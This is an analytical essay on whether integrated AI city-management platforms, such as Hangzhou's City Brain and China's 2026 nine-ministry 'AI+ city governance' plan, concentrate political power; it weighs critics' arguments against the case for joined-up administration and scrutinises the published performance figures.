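# Whether integrated AI control platforms for cities are a pathway to concentrated power

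## What an integrated city platform is and what concentrated power means

An integrated city platform is a system that combines data from several city services and uses artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse them, and sometimes to act on them. It usually covers traffic, and often water, parking, emergency response and environmental monitoring as well. In China such a platform is usually called a "city brain", after the one that the technology company Alibaba and the government of Hangzhou, an eastern city of about 12 million people, began in 2016.

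Cities have traditionally run these services through separate agencies, each with its own records and control room. This makes them slow to handle problems that cross agency lines, but it also means that many people have to cooperate before anything large happens, and any of them can delay it. A platform that speeds up coordination might also remove this check, which is the simplest worry about concentrated power. The longer-term worry is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as AI takes over their roles in the economy, culture and the state.

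Whether an integrated city platform is a pathway to concentrated power depends a lot on what the platform does. The term "city brain" can mean either a wall of screens that displays traffic or software that changes the traffic lights by itself.

### From sensors to action

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Future Cities Advisory Outlook 2025*, a report for the United Nations agency for cities, repeat a saying that they call the starting point of the Hangzhou project: the greatest distance in the world is the one between traffic lights and traffic cameras. The cameras collected data all day while the lights ran through a preset program, because nothing connected the two. (The main author, Wang Jian, founded Alibaba Cloud, the company's computing business, and helped to launch City Brain. His account is a good guide to what the builders meant to build and a weaker one to how well it works.)

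An integrated city platform has several layers. The bottom layer consists of sensors, including cameras, magnetic detectors in the road, satellite positioning in vehicles, and meters on pipes and cables. Above it is a layer of shared data. The main work here is getting agencies to agree on formats and on how to index records by time and place, so that the water company's record of a pipe and the highway department's record of the road above it refer to the same spot. The next layer contains models that detect what is happening now and predict what will happen soon. The top layer acts on what the models detect and predict. *City brain* (2019), a technical paper on the Alibaba system by Zhang, Hua and colleagues, describes the same sequence, from "cognition" through prediction to "intervention".

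*One AI to rule them all* (Cugurullo, 2021) describes how a platform manages traffic. The platform combines live data from hundreds of street cameras with maps and weather forecasts, its models predict where and when jams will form, and its software adjusts the traffic lights ahead of time.

The lower layers can be valuable without the top one. Wang and colleagues report that Hangzhou had about 3 million registered vehicles when City Brain first counted how many were moving at peak times and found around 300,000. The count changed how officials thought about congestion without giving anyone new control over traffic.

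The layers also differ in how easily they grow. Cugurullo stresses that digital platforms are modular, so an operator can add a new service without rebuilding the rest. Alibaba did this with an "Environment Brain" that forecasts waste, solar output and companies' carbon footprints. He concludes that such a platform can expand without any immediate physical limit. That seems right for data and prediction but much less so for the top layer, because each water valve brought under remote control needs a motor, a communications link and its owner's consent.

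### Four levels of authority

It helps to divide the top layer into four levels, because "doing something" can mean anything from lighting up a dot on a map to shutting off a district's water. The levels are showing, advising, dispatching staff, and actuation, which means directly changing something in the world from the platform.

Suppose a water main bursts under a busy road. Pressure drops in the pipe, a camera picks up water on the tarmac, and cars slow down. The platform's models link these signals into one event, locate it, and predict that the junction will flood within fifteen minutes. Every platform does roughly the same thing up to this point.

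If the platform only displays information, the burst appears on a shared map in a command centre, a room where staff of several agencies watch the same screens and coordinate their response. The water company, the police and the bus operator learn of it at once, and each responds as it would have anyway, but sooner. Even this requires pipe records that many cities have never pooled. Under an action plan for 2025–2027 on the website of China's Ministry of Transport, officials are to gather records of water, drainage, power, gas and heating networks, including their condition, in a city "intelligent hub". Pooling those records lets hub staff locate valves but not operate them.

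An advising platform also recommends which valves to close and which streets should take the diverted traffic. The duty engineer can reject the recommendation, so formally the engineer keeps full authority. In practice, how much authority shifts to the platform depends on how often engineers reject its recommendations and whether they have the time and information to judge them. An engineer who approves every recommendation within seconds still signs off on each action but has more or less stopped deciding what to do.

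With dispatching, the software itself sends the repair crew and the traffic officers. A person still turns the valve, but the software takes over the foreman's authority to decide which job comes first. Cities already do this for small faults. Wang and colleagues report that in Beijing and Hangzhou, software spots broken streetlights and missing manhole covers on camera and issues the repair orders automatically. The crew can still phone in to object that an order makes no sense, which is a modest check.

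Under actuation, the platform closes motorised valves and turns the approach lights red without a person approving or carrying out the decision. People are involved only beforehand, when someone sets the rules, and afterwards, if someone has the means to override. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (Han, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI software for cities, describes a research example in which software reads sensors in a water network and schedules the opening and closing of valves and hydrants to stop a contaminant from spreading.

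One platform can sit on different rungs of this ladder for different services. It might operate the traffic lights, dispatch street repairs and only display the water network, so it makes little sense to ask how much authority the platform has in general. The rungs also rank how directly software acts, not how much is at stake. Extending a green light by six seconds is actuation but hardly matters, while advice on which neighbourhood gets the pumps in a flood is two rungs lower and could matter enormously.

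### Hangzhou, 2016 to 2025

Alibaba Cloud dates the public announcement of City Brain to a computing conference in Hangzhou in 2016, where Wang described real-time analysis of the whole city and the automatic allocation of public resources. So the ambition was citywide from the beginning. The first job was traffic, in a city that had about 2.6 million vehicles and some of the worst congestion in China. By July 2019, the city's English-language website reported in eHangzhou's *Hangzhou's smart city solution expands application scenarios* (2019), nine further "scenarios" were under way and the system had spread to parking and medical treatment. (A scenario, in the builders' vocabulary, is one public problem that several departments tackle through the platform.)

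Hangzhou's administration changed along with the software. Wang and colleagues record that in 2017 Hangzhou became the first Chinese city to set up a Data Resources Administration. In 2018 it released a version of City Brain with a "central system" for work across departments, and the platform eventually integrated the data systems of more than 50 departments. In late 2020 the standing committee of the municipal congress adopted an ordinance on City Brain, and the province then approved it. According to the platform's builders, the ordinance made it a legal duty for departments to share data with each other, which had previously been discretionary.

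The platform's most striking use in these years came during the pandemic and involved no machinery. Through a service named Qinqing Online, the city cross-checked government records to work out which firms qualified for relief, then paid them without paperwork or human approval. Wang and colleagues put one week's total at 149,000 payments worth 10.9 billion yuan. This arguably counts as actuation, because software changed bank balances without a clerk's involvement. Small firms in 2020 presumably found the service very welcome, but it made eligibility depend on whatever the records and matching rules contained.

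Hangzhou announced version 3.0 of its City Brain on 31 March 2025. eHangzhou's *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance* (2025) calls this a launch and ties it to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, but the journalist Zhu Jingning, writing the following week, describes "plans to develop" it. The 25 scenarios and 475 indicators of urban health in Zhu's article belong to the system that was already running, not to version 3.0. The first version of that system dealt with traffic, city management and the pandemic, and the second built a digital framework for running a very large city.

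Version 3.0 is supposed to become an "urban intelligent entity", which Zhu explains as a system that perceives its surroundings, decides autonomously and acts unprompted. The examples given are more limited. One is a sleep and mental-health assistant that handles 17,000 consultations a day. Another answers civil-affairs questions in under a minute, which used to take staff ten. eHangzhou also describes a virtual police officer who guides residents through household registration, and a monitor for geological surveys that had issued 2,434 risk alerts across 1,743 projects. Nearly all of these tools display information or give advice. They do not show that Hangzhou had given a language model control of its valves and gates in 2025, though the city is clearly moving towards more autonomous systems. National policy had supported this for years. Wang and colleagues credit the State Council's 2017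 AI development plan with helping to move AI from research into everyday city governance.

### What language models and agents add

Han and colleagues trace automatic control in cities to the rule-based systems of the early 1980s. Cities around the world use two rule-based traffic systems, SCOOT and SCATS, which adjust signal timings in real time by applying preset logic to sensor readings. Concern about integrated platforms is newer than these systems, so automatic control cannot by itself be what makes a platform worrying.

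The next generation of controllers learned their own rules through reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score. At a junction, the software observes the queues on each approach (the state), chooses which direction gets a green light (the action) and receives a reward that falls as waiting times rise. Over many rounds, usually in simulation, it finds a policy that maximises the total reward. These controllers can be very good at their one task, but one trained on junctions can't help with a burst pipe. Han and colleagues also note that such controllers transfer poorly to new settings, cope badly with unexpected events and are hard to interpret.

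Language models can be used for many different tasks because they accept instructions in ordinary language, read regulations and incident reports, and use other software. An agent is an AI system that uses these abilities to carry out a task in several steps, with little human direction between them. Han and colleagues describe an agent's cycle as perceiving, remembering, planning, acting and learning from the results. For the burst main, an agent could read the pressure alarm, look up what happened the last time that pipe failed, break the job into parts, run a traffic simulation for the diversion and send out the work orders. If it had permission, it could also issue the command that switches the signals, which Han and colleagues list in their survey among the actions open to an agent. They considered the field to be at an early stage in 2025.

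Integrated platforms probably bear on concentrated power mainly by making city services easier to connect. With older software, engineers had to build each connection between two services by hand, and that work kept many controls separate whether or not anyone wanted them separate. An agent that can use each agency's existing interfaces reduces the work. It also lets one official ask in plain words for something that used to require a team of specialists, any of whom might have questioned the request.

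### Concentration, control and leverage

Power concentration here means a fall in the number of people who have a real say over important decisions or can block them. Cugurullo uses centralisation differently, to mean that a single AI holds the power to know a city and the power to govern it, which many human and artificial intelligences previously shared. Either can occur without the other. If six agencies can each veto the settings of one AI, control runs through a single system but many people still have a say. A mayor who alone directs six unconnected programs holds concentrated power without a central system. Cugurullo grants that City Brain cannot function without engineers, data analysts and builders, but their work does not in itself give them a say over important decisions.

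Automation can make it hard to count whose agreement a decision needs. In the burst main example, suppose that closing the road used to require the agreement of the water company and the traffic police. Now the platform closes it automatically, without anyone's agreement at the time, whenever a burst exceeds a certain size. If the two bodies wrote that rule together, they still have a say in closures, and little power has been concentrated. If the mayor's office wrote it alone, both bodies have lost a veto. Concentration therefore depends on who can set or override the rules. The decision also has to be important. Most road closures for leaks are not, but rationing water in a drought or closing streets during a protest would be.

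A single point of control is a place from which one person, office or system can direct several services at once. Whether a command centre is one depends on its equipment and permissions. If the water company's staff can operate only the water company's equipment, for example, and other staff are similarly limited, they share a view of the city's services but control them separately. A single point of control makes power easier to concentrate, because whoever captures it can direct all the services connected to it.

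Leverage is the ability to make people comply by threatening or restricting something they depend on. An official uses leverage by closing a water valve and telling residents that their supply will return when they call off a demonstration. The platform would send the valve the same command for a pipe repair, so a list of what a platform can operate is not enough to tell whether anyone is using it as leverage. Precision does matter, because an official who can only cut off a whole district will punish supporters along with opponents, and so has a reason to hesitate. That reason disappears once the official can cut off a single building or account.

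### Infrastructural and despotic power

In 1984 the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished infrastructural power, a state's capacity to carry out its decisions throughout society, from despotic power, its freedom to make those decisions without consulting anyone. He traced infrastructural power to fairly mundane techniques: central services with a division of labour, a population that can read the laws, common money and measures, and fast communication and transport. An integrated city platform would fit easily on that list.

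The two kinds of power vary independently. An ancient emperor could order an execution on a whim but had little control over a village three weeks' ride away. A modern democratic government can tax nearly every worker's wages but cannot raise the rate without winning a vote.

A city can therefore gain infrastructural power without gaining despotic power. If a platform cuts the time needed to close a road from forty minutes to two, the city is better able to carry out its decisions. Whether the mayor may close the road to stop a march still depends on the law, the courts and the council, which the software does not change.

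This reassurance has a weakness, because some limits on rulers have always been practical ones. A mayor who had the legal right to close every road at once, but needed staff from four agencies to do it, had to bargain with those agencies. If the mayor no longer needs the staff, the bargaining ends even though the law hasn't changed. In that case, a gain in infrastructural power becomes something close to despotic power. In his later work, Mann also pointed out that infrastructural power runs in both directions, since the same roads and records that carry a state's orders help citizens to organise and hold it to account. A city platform could do that too, if councillors and residents can see what is on it.

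### What "pathway" requires

To call these platforms a pathway to concentrated power is to make a causal claim. The platform must make concentration more likely than it would otherwise be. If $C$ stands for concentration, the claim is that

$$P(C \mid \text{platform}) > P(C \mid \text{no platform})$$

where both sides refer to the same city with everything else about it unchanged. Finding that platforms and concentration occur together falls well short of this, because a government that is already centralising is just the sort of government that would buy one. Imagine that over ten years 30 of every 100 cities with a platform see agencies lose their vetoes, against 10 of every 100 without. Ambitious mayors who like both new technology and merged departments could account for the whole gap.

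In Hangzhou, the effects of the law and the platform are hard to separate. The city's ordinance requires departments to share data they could once withhold, so they have lost a way of blocking action. The ordinance made that change rather than the software, but it is hard to imagine anyone drafting it if the City Brain had not needed the data. Better evidence would come from cities that acquired a platform for an unrelated reason, such as a national grant, or from tracing a decision that stopped needing an agency's consent because the platform made the agency's cooperation unnecessary.

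The claim does not require that concentration be inevitable or that anybody intend it, but it does need an estimate of how much a platform raises the chance. A platform that raises it from 10 to 12 per cent is technically a pathway, but few people would dismantle a working flood-warning system over that increase. A platform could even lower the chance in places where one police chief used to dominate because only the police had the information, and a shared map now lets others argue back. The estimate also depends on what a city would have without a shared platform. Realistically, that may be six separate AI systems leased from the same supplier, and it is seldom the old agencies with their paper files.

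## The case that unified platforms concentrate power

In his 2021 essay on city brains, Cugurullo argues that AI is ending the division of city government into separate agencies, and that Chinese cities are converging on a single AI that does the work of many offices. He expects this to concentrate power, and his reasons are stronger when taken together.

### Growth, pooled data and the single system

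The platforms tend to grow because they are modular. According to Cugurullo, Alibaba's City Brain had expanded into healthcare, supply chains and finance by 2021. Each extension probably looks sensible to the officials who approve it, because a city that already pays for cameras, servers and analysts can add flood monitoring for less than a separate agency would spend building it from scratch. The council may therefore approve a dozen small additions without ever voting on whether one system should cover everything.

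Pooling also separates data from the purpose for which an agency collected it. An electricity company reads a smart meter to calculate a bill, and the highway department films a junction to time the traffic lights. Once both records are in the same platform, Cugurullo argues, analysts can combine them regardless of origin for something else, such as working out who is at home and who visits. This is function creep, the use of a system or its data for purposes other than those for which it was approved. He doesn't consider it unique to China, since Google and Facebook also repurpose personal data. Function creep is relevant to the concentration of power because agencies, as in Hangzhou, lose the ability to block new uses by withholding their records.

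Cugurullo thinks that residents without a background in computer science would struggle to follow the platform's algorithms, and that perhaps only data analysts could fully understand the platform. Most residents never understood how the water company set its pumping pressures either, but they or a journalist could ask an engineer who did. Residents will find a decision much harder to contest when nobody they can ask is able to reconstruct how it was made.

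The main argument is that these platforms now combine the power to know what is happening in a city with the power to govern it. Each power is limited when held separately. A statistics office might know everything about a city and still be unable to close a road, while the police can close the road but have to ask other people what is going on. Cugurullo extends the argument to many cities. Alibaba had installed City Brain in more than twenty, including Kuala Lumpur, and he foresees one AI ruling many of them. That seems much too quick, because cities running copies of the same software share a supplier but would share a ruler only if somebody could control all the copies.

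His later work moves from running the city to planning it. Cugurullo and Xu (2025), in *When AIs become oracles*, describe city brains that use language models to predict a city's future so that officials can intervene in the present. They studied one in Haidian, a district of Beijing. According to Trinity College Dublin's *New research outlines pitfalls of posthuman, AI governance in real-world "city brain" project*, policymakers use the models' predictions to write new policies, and over 500 Chinese cities are developing city brains. The researchers warn that policy loses transparency and accountability when it rests on models that nobody can interpret, and that citizens drop out of the process. If they are right, whoever decides which predicted futures officials see shapes the choice before anyone votes on it.

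### Silos as a safeguard

Much of this case predates the city brain. Kitchin (2013) warned in *The real-time city?* that command and control systems centralise decisions in a few offices, even where the city publishes some of its data. At the time, nearly all such systems dealt with a single issue and belonged to a single agency. Each agency had a limited view of the city from a fixed position, and nobody could combine these views because agencies communicated badly or refused to share.

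Kitchin saw that changing in Rio de Janeiro, where the city government and IBM had built an operations centre that brought together data from thirty agencies. The mayor, Eduardo Paes, said he wanted "to knock down silos" between departments. Silos are a nuisance to administrators, but Kitchin's argument implies that they were also an unplanned protection.

*Urban Operating Systems* (Marvin and Luque-Ayala, 2017) traces the design of these systems partly to enterprise resource planning, business software that links a company's finance, staff and supply records to one database. Companies that bought it often had to reorganise their work to fit the software. It argues that the urban versions break a city into standard modules and reconnect them through a central platform, which becomes an "obligatory passage point" that everyone has to go through to get anything done. Local knowledge counts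 only if somebody can enter it as data. For example, a bus driver may know that an underpass floods an hour before the sensor reacts, but can't record this in the system unless the software has a field for it.

Marvin and Luque-Ayala examine a 2012 IBM administration guide that lists dispersed control among a city's key problems, along with isolated systems and slow updates. Anyone who regards dispersed control as a safeguard would find it strange to see it listed as a problem. Still, manuals and promotional diagrams from IBM, Microsoft and Hitachi are much better evidence of what suppliers wanted to sell than of what cities got. Marvin and Luque-Ayala concede that firms had great trouble selling a complete package to any single city and ended up selling dashboards, control rooms and sensor platforms as separate products.

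### Does the AI itself hold the power?

Cugurullo expects cities to leave more and more humans out of the loop until most of the power lies with the AI itself, which might become an enlightened ruler or a tyrant. The rest of the case doesn't depend on this prediction.

His own description has people in charge at nearly every step. Alibaba chooses which functions to add, and policymakers use the platform's picture of the traffic to intervene. In Haidian, officials turn the models' visions into policy. *Tyranny of City Brain* (Liyanage, 2024) treats the AI as a tool China's government uses to upgrade its own surveillance, which leaves power firmly with the rulers. As long as somebody can change the settings and would know when to, software that sets the traffic lights has roughly the kind of power over them that a thermostat has over a boiler.

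Cugurullo has a point about knowing when to overrule the system. Suppose officials spend years following forecasts they cannot evaluate, and the staff who could have produced a rival forecast retire. The officials can still formally reject a forecast, but in practice they have lost their say through the platform. This counts as power concentration even though no other person has gained that power, and even if "the AI rules" is a misleading description of what happened. Researchers could test how far this has gone by checking how often officials overrule the system and whether they can give reasons when they don't.

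Kitchin notes that data-driven systems let managers defend decisions that raise ethical concerns by saying, "It's not me, it's the data!" Critics who say that an AI governs the city unintentionally give managers much the same excuse.

### Whether the technology requires central authority

If people hold the power, they could presumably choose to share it, so critics need a reason to think that a unified platform pushes towards central authority whatever its owners intend. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1986) provides the usual framework. It defines politics as arrangements of power and authority among people, and the activities within those arrangements, and describes two ways a technology can be political.

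In some cases the design of a device settles a dispute within a community, often without anyone meaning it to. Winner's example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although those who remained produced more tomatoes. As far as Winner knew, nobody had plotted this. A city platform's permission settings could have a similar effect. If the software comes with one administrator account that can change everyone else's access, the supplier has more or less decided who holds final authority over the platform, perhaps without recognizing this as a constitutional question.

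Other technologies seem to require a certain kind of authority, or at least to be strongly compatible with it, however people set them up. The atomic bomb is the clearest example of a requirement, because nobody can safely keep one without a strict chain of command. Solar power is an example of strong compatibility. Its advocates think it suits local, democratic control but don't claim it would stop working under a dictator.

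An integrated city platform can clearly work without central control, unlike the bomb, because agencies can exchange data on request while each keeps its own database and controls, which is a federated design. The weaker claim, that such a platform is compatible with central control, is fairly plausible. Somebody has to choose the common formats, settle arguments over whose record is correct, and decide which service gives way when an ambulance route conflicts with a flood diversion. One office can do these jobs more easily than a committee of six, and doing them gives it a say that it previously lacked. But authority over the system need not become authority over the city, since an office can decide how to index the water pipes without gaining the power to decide who goes without water.

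### Watching and cutting off

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a shared system that its users built for convenience can become an instrument of coercion. One of its two cases is SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment instructions. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared becoming dependent on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. SWIFT grew from about 500 member firms in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in 2016, by which time a bank could hardly do without it. It had become a hub that the United States and its allies could compel to hand over information and to shut others out.

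Farrell and Newman distinguish two effects. In the panopticon effect, whoever has authority over a hub can see what passes through it. In the chokepoint effect, they can deny others the use of it. A government can use either effect only if it has jurisdiction over the hub and suitable institutions at home. The United States had what it needed to monitor internet communications, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off.

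Farrell and Newman wrote about states and global networks, so applying their concept to a city is an analogy. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it more generally as an actor exploiting its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others "in a contained system". This definition is easier to apply to a city, which is quite well contained in at least one respect, because a household can't switch to the next city's water mains.

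The panopticon effect applies well to city platforms. If every agency's records pass through one platform, whoever controls access can see the water company's pressure readings and the police's camera feeds without asking either of them. The chokepoint effect applies less well. Excluding a bank from SWIFT stops its payment messages because they travel through SWIFT, but a platform that only displays water pressure can't stop the water. The platform becomes a chokepoint once it operates the valves, or once an agency can no longer do its job without the shared data. In the second case, a mayor's office could make a stubborn agency comply by restricting its access, and residents might never hear about it.

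The two cases also differ in who was in charge beforehand. No single government had authority over all the world's banks, so control of the hub gave some states power they could not easily have had otherwise. A mayor usually already has some legal authority over the city's departments, so the platform might not add much to it.

### The argument in five premises

The full argument needs five claims about the world, and different evidence would refute each.

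1. Cities are joining their services on shared platforms. The figure of 500 Chinese cities supports this, but "developing a city brain" could mean almost anything. Auditors would refute the premise if they opened up these systems and found mostly separate products under a common name. The difficulty that firms had in selling complete packages is some evidence in that direction.

2. Joining the services lets one place direct them. Permission records would refute this for a given city if they showed that each agency alone can operate its own equipment. The premise looks shaky in Rio, the same centre that worried Kitchin. Luque-Ayala and Marvin, in *The maintenance of urban circulation*, drew on interviews from 2014 and reported that each agency there remained autonomous, with its own control room, operating systems and response protocols. They write that the cameras, alarms and maps create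 an "illusion of total control".

3. Whoever holds that place can act with fewer people's consent. To test this, researchers could take the same kinds of decision before and after the platform arrived, such as closing a main road or restricting water, and count the people and bodies that could have stopped each one. The count has to include those who write the rules as well as those who approve individual actions. If it hasn't fallen, and agencies that refuse still get their way, then the platform has made the city faster without concentrating power.

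4. The arrangement is hard to undo. Kitchin observes that software can entirely replace both the older equipment and the unwritten knowledge of the staff who ran it. He also warns of lock-in, where leaving a supplier costs so much that the customer stays, though he doesn't consider it inevitable. Farrell and Newman add that a challenger to an established hub has to persuade many users to leave together. Several cities that split up a platform or changed supplier within a year or two, at a tolerable cost, would count heavily against this premise.

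5. Local control adds up to wider control. This could happen because a national government or a supplier can reach into many cities' platforms, or because many cities separately lose their internal checks until few independent local governments remain. Evidence that cities keep outsiders from operating their systems, and go on defying national governments when they disagree, would count against it. This premise has the least behind it so far. Cugurullo's twenty cities show that a product spread, which is a long way from showing that control did.

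Concentration within a single city requires all of the first three premises to be true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be $0.8^3 \approx 51$ per cent, and the chance of all five would be $0.8^5 \approx 33$ per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why someone can find every step likely and still doubt the whole argument. Even if the last two premises are false, the critics could still argue that power would be concentrated within one city for as long as it keeps the platform, and that could be bad enough for the people who live there.

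## The case that joined-up control is good administration

The people who build city brains think divided control is more dangerous than integrated control. When there is a gas leak, for example, the gas company has to close the supply, the fire service needs to know what else lies under the street, the police have to clear the area, and ambulances have to get through the diverted traffic. If each agency learns of the leak only when the previous one phones, people can die because of the delay.

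In *Alibaba Cloud Launched 'ET City Brain 2.0' in Hangzhou* (2018), an article on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, a firefighter surnamed Fan recalled that crews used to call units one by one after receiving a report. The new version of City Brain was supposed to give them the water pressure, the nearest hydrants and the location of gas pipes straight away.

Some rough arithmetic shows why this could matter. Suppose a control room has to reach five agencies and each call takes three minutes. The fifth agency hears after fifteen minutes, while a shared alert reaches all five almost at once. Calls also go astray. If each has a 95 per cent chance of reaching the right person, the chance that all five do is $0.95^5 \approx 77$ per cent. (A shared alert can fail for everybody at the same moment, so a sensible city keeps the phone numbers.)

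Wang Jian originally complained more about waste than danger. In a 2017 article, Wang wrote that one person would need over 100 years to watch what a single city's traffic cameras record in a day, so most of the footage went unused. Wang and colleagues have since expanded this into a theory of city government. They compare the city to a living organism, which needs a brain to coordinate its functions, and argue that a city acting as a whole wastes the least. As a test, they ask whether a city could develop well on 10 per cent of the resources it uses now. They accept that departments exist to allow specialisation, but think daily operations have to be integrated, because a traffic jam results from planning, construction and residents' habits as well as traffic management.

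The comparison with an organism leaves out disagreement. Unlike organs, a water company and a fire service can want different things for good reasons.

Conflicts between services in an emergency are the best argument for a single dispatcher rather than a shared map. Firefighters may want full pressure in a main that the water company wants to shut. Cutting the electricity near a gas leak removes a source of sparks but might stop the lifts in a hospital. Somebody has to choose within minutes, and a meeting of equals is a poor way to do it. But a city can meet this need by giving one incident commander authority that lapses when the emergency ends. A permanent platform has no such end date, so emergencies are a much better argument for temporary unified command than for permanent command.

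Defenders of integration can also reasonably argue that silos are an unreliable protection for residents. A department may withhold its records only to guard its budget, and residents have no say in when it withholds them.

### The nine-ministry plan

This reasoning is now national policy in China. On 19 November 2026 the Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development and eight other ministries and agencies, including those for transport, emergency management and data, signed *住房城乡建设部等9部门关于实施"人工智能+城市治理"行动的意见* (2026), an opinion on using AI in city governance. The national internet regulator posted it on 4 December. The opinion sets goals for local departments and is not evidence that any city has met them.

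The ministries' goals for 2030 are landmark projects, methods that other cities can copy, and "city-governance agents" built on technology that China controls. Cities are to pool their governance data across departments and levels of government, using common standards and interfaces. Sensors on bridges, tunnels, and gas, water, drainage and heating pipes are to help warn of risks, and the ministries want cities to connect sensor data to a central hub for fire safety, traffic management and emergency command. Officials should be able to view the whole city on one screen, with unified dispatch and a coordinated response.

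"Unified dispatch" could mean that one office gives the orders, or that several agencies share a list of incidents and each directs its own staff. The first would remove vetoes and the second might not, but the ministries don't specify which they mean. They also don't list the actions an agent may take without a person's approval.

The plan also goes well beyond rescue work. The ministries want AI to help analyse criminal cases and public incidents, and they list public order among the fields in which cities should build datasets. Records that a city pools to detect gas leaks could therefore gradually come to be used for policing.

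The ministries also invite "social capital", a Chinese policy term for investment from outside the government's budget, into building and operating these services. This could bring in skills that a city lacks, but it gives another party a role in running the system.

As safeguards, the ministries require security assessments of specialised large models under national rules, and they want a system for filing algorithms with the authorities. They also call for security reviews of important data, ethics governance and emergency procedures, and suggest trying development methods that keep data within its owner's domain. These measures might well catch an insecure model, but they would do little to stop an official from using a secure one for a bad purpose.

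### Hefei's pipes

Wang Fei's *活力中国调研行丨能监测、慧预警、快处置，"智慧大脑"守护城市生命线* (2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes a system in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, that uses AI models and 92,000 sets of networked sensors to check pipes, roads, bridges and lifts around the clock. Yuan Hongyong, head of the Tsinghua University institute in Hefei that houses the provincial monitoring centre, told reporters that the accident rate in the city's underground pipes had fallen 60 per cent since the system came into use. All 16 of Anhui's prefecture-level cities now have such a system, and it has spread to more than 100 cities nationwide.

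The mechanism is plausible. Yuan's institute studies how a risk in one system passes to another. For example, gas can seep into a sewer, and a gas company that monitors only its own pipes could miss the build-up.

The size of the effect is much harder to judge, because Yuan gave neither a baseline year nor the number of accidents. The fall could be luck if it was from ten accidents a year to four, but hardly if it was from 1,000 to 400. If the underlying rate hadn't changed and two years had 14 accidents between them, the second year would still have four or fewer about 9 per cent of the time. Hefei may also have replaced old pipes in the same period. And the figure comes from the head of an institute with an obvious interest in the system's success. The system's spread to other cities is little evidence that it works, since the national government tells cities to install such monitoring.

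Even if the 60 per cent figure is accurate, the benefit comes from monitoring and early warning. It supports pooling sensor data, but gives no particular reason to put one office in control of every utility's valves.

### Where Hangzhou's 15 per cent comes from

The best-known claim about City Brain is that it improved Hangzhou's traffic by 15 per cent. Wang and colleagues describe this as a gain in "traffic flow efficiency" in pilot zones and cite a CNN article (2019). That article does not contain that measurement. Its closest figure is a McKinsey Global Institute forecast that cities using such systems could cut commutes by 15 to 20 per cent by 2025.

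Alibaba's first claim, in October 2016, was smaller. Alibaba Cloud (2016) announced that traffic speed had risen by 11 per cent in a pilot that had started only the month before in Xiaoshan, a district of Hangzhou. SHINE's *Brainpower to tackle city traffic headache* reported that the average gain was about 3 per cent and that only some roads reached 11. South China Morning Post's *Alibaba Cloud to use artificial intelligence to smooth Hangzhou traffic flow* reported that the pilot began just after Hangzhou hosted the G20 summit under strict traffic controls. The weeks before the pilot would therefore be an unusual baseline.

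The 15 per cent seems to date from October 2017, when the project presented its first year of results at a conference. Wang's article the following month reports that new signal timings at 128 junctions had cut overall passage time by 15.3 per cent. Marbridge Consulting's *Alibaba Launches 'City Brain 1.0' Smart City System Management Platform* (2017), which summarises a Chinese newspaper report from that October, gives the same figure for the test areas. Neither account mentions an outside body that checked the figure.

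Later sources used the number to describe different things. Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* gives it as a 15.3 per cent rise in average speed at the same number of junctions, and Beijing Review's *Free Flowing* gives it as a rise in the "fluidity" of traffic. Alibaba's product page for *City brain* lists a 15 per cent rise in speed on roads in Xiaoshan. Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Hangzhou City Brain makes life easier* (2020) credits 104 smart traffic lights in that district with getting cars through junctions 15 per cent faster. Japanese officials who visited Alibaba in January 2019 listed both a 15 per cent gain in speed and a 15 per cent cut in passage time in the Cabinet Office of Japan's *中国杭州市現地視察報告 ①アリババ本社* (2019).

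Cutting the time over a fixed distance by 15.3 per cent raises the speed by a factor of $1/(1-0.153) \approx 1.18$, or 18 per cent, so the time and speed figures are not interchangeable. The Xiaoshan figure may come from a separate measurement, or it may be the same result after several retellings. Either way, when 15 per cent appears in half a dozen places, it probably comes from one project's own numbers each time.

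### Ambulances, number plates and the missing comparison

The case for integration is stronger for ambulances than for ordinary traffic, because traffic lights can clear a path only if they receive information from the emergency call. Wang wrote that City Brain did this in Xiaoshan and halved the average arrival time. China Daily (2018) reported that the district's traffic police ran more than 60 field tests, and that emergency vehicles became 50 per cent more efficient and saved seven minutes on an average mission. The average trip used to take 14 minutes if that means the time was halved, or 21 if it means the vehicles travelled 50 per cent faster. Either way, saving seven minutes would matter enormously to somebody in cardiac arrest, though the tests could overstate the benefit if the police chose the route and the hour. Linking emergency calls to traffic lights also requires far less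 integration than pooling the records of 50 departments.

Pooled information also seems to have helped with parking. Wang and colleagues, using figures from Hangzhou's urban management bureau, report that the city connected 6,300 car parks to one platform. Each space went from serving 1.6 cars a day to 1.85, which they count as equivalent to 250,000 new spaces.

Wang and colleagues' boldest claim is that intelligence can replace both driving restrictions and new roads. They base it on Nanchang, a city of over 5 million people that had restricted driving by number plate for 11 years. It lifted the rule in December 2020, after installing a city brain. Between 2019 and 2022 the average speed rose from 31.9 to 38.0 km/h and the congestion index fell from 1.31 to 1.27, even though the number of vehicles grew by 26.5 per cent.

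A congestion index is usually the actual travel time divided by the time the same trip takes on empty roads. If Nanchang's works this way, the two measures together imply a surprisingly large rise in the speed on empty roads, of over 15 per cent, from about $1.31 \times 31.9 \approx 41.8$ km/h to $1.27 \times 38.0 \approx 48.3$ km/h. Better signal timing might explain some of this, but new roads or a change in which roads the city measured would explain it more easily. Pandemic restrictions also kept many people in China at home in 2022.

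Newer figures have similar problems. Shanghai Observer's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) reports that average speed at a junction near a hospital rose from 17.5 to 26.4 km/h. An AI system had traced the jam to the hospital's full car park, and the authorities responded with a lane that changes direction with demand. The diagnosis was useful, but officials tend to intervene when a junction is at its worst, and some of those junctions would have improved anyway.

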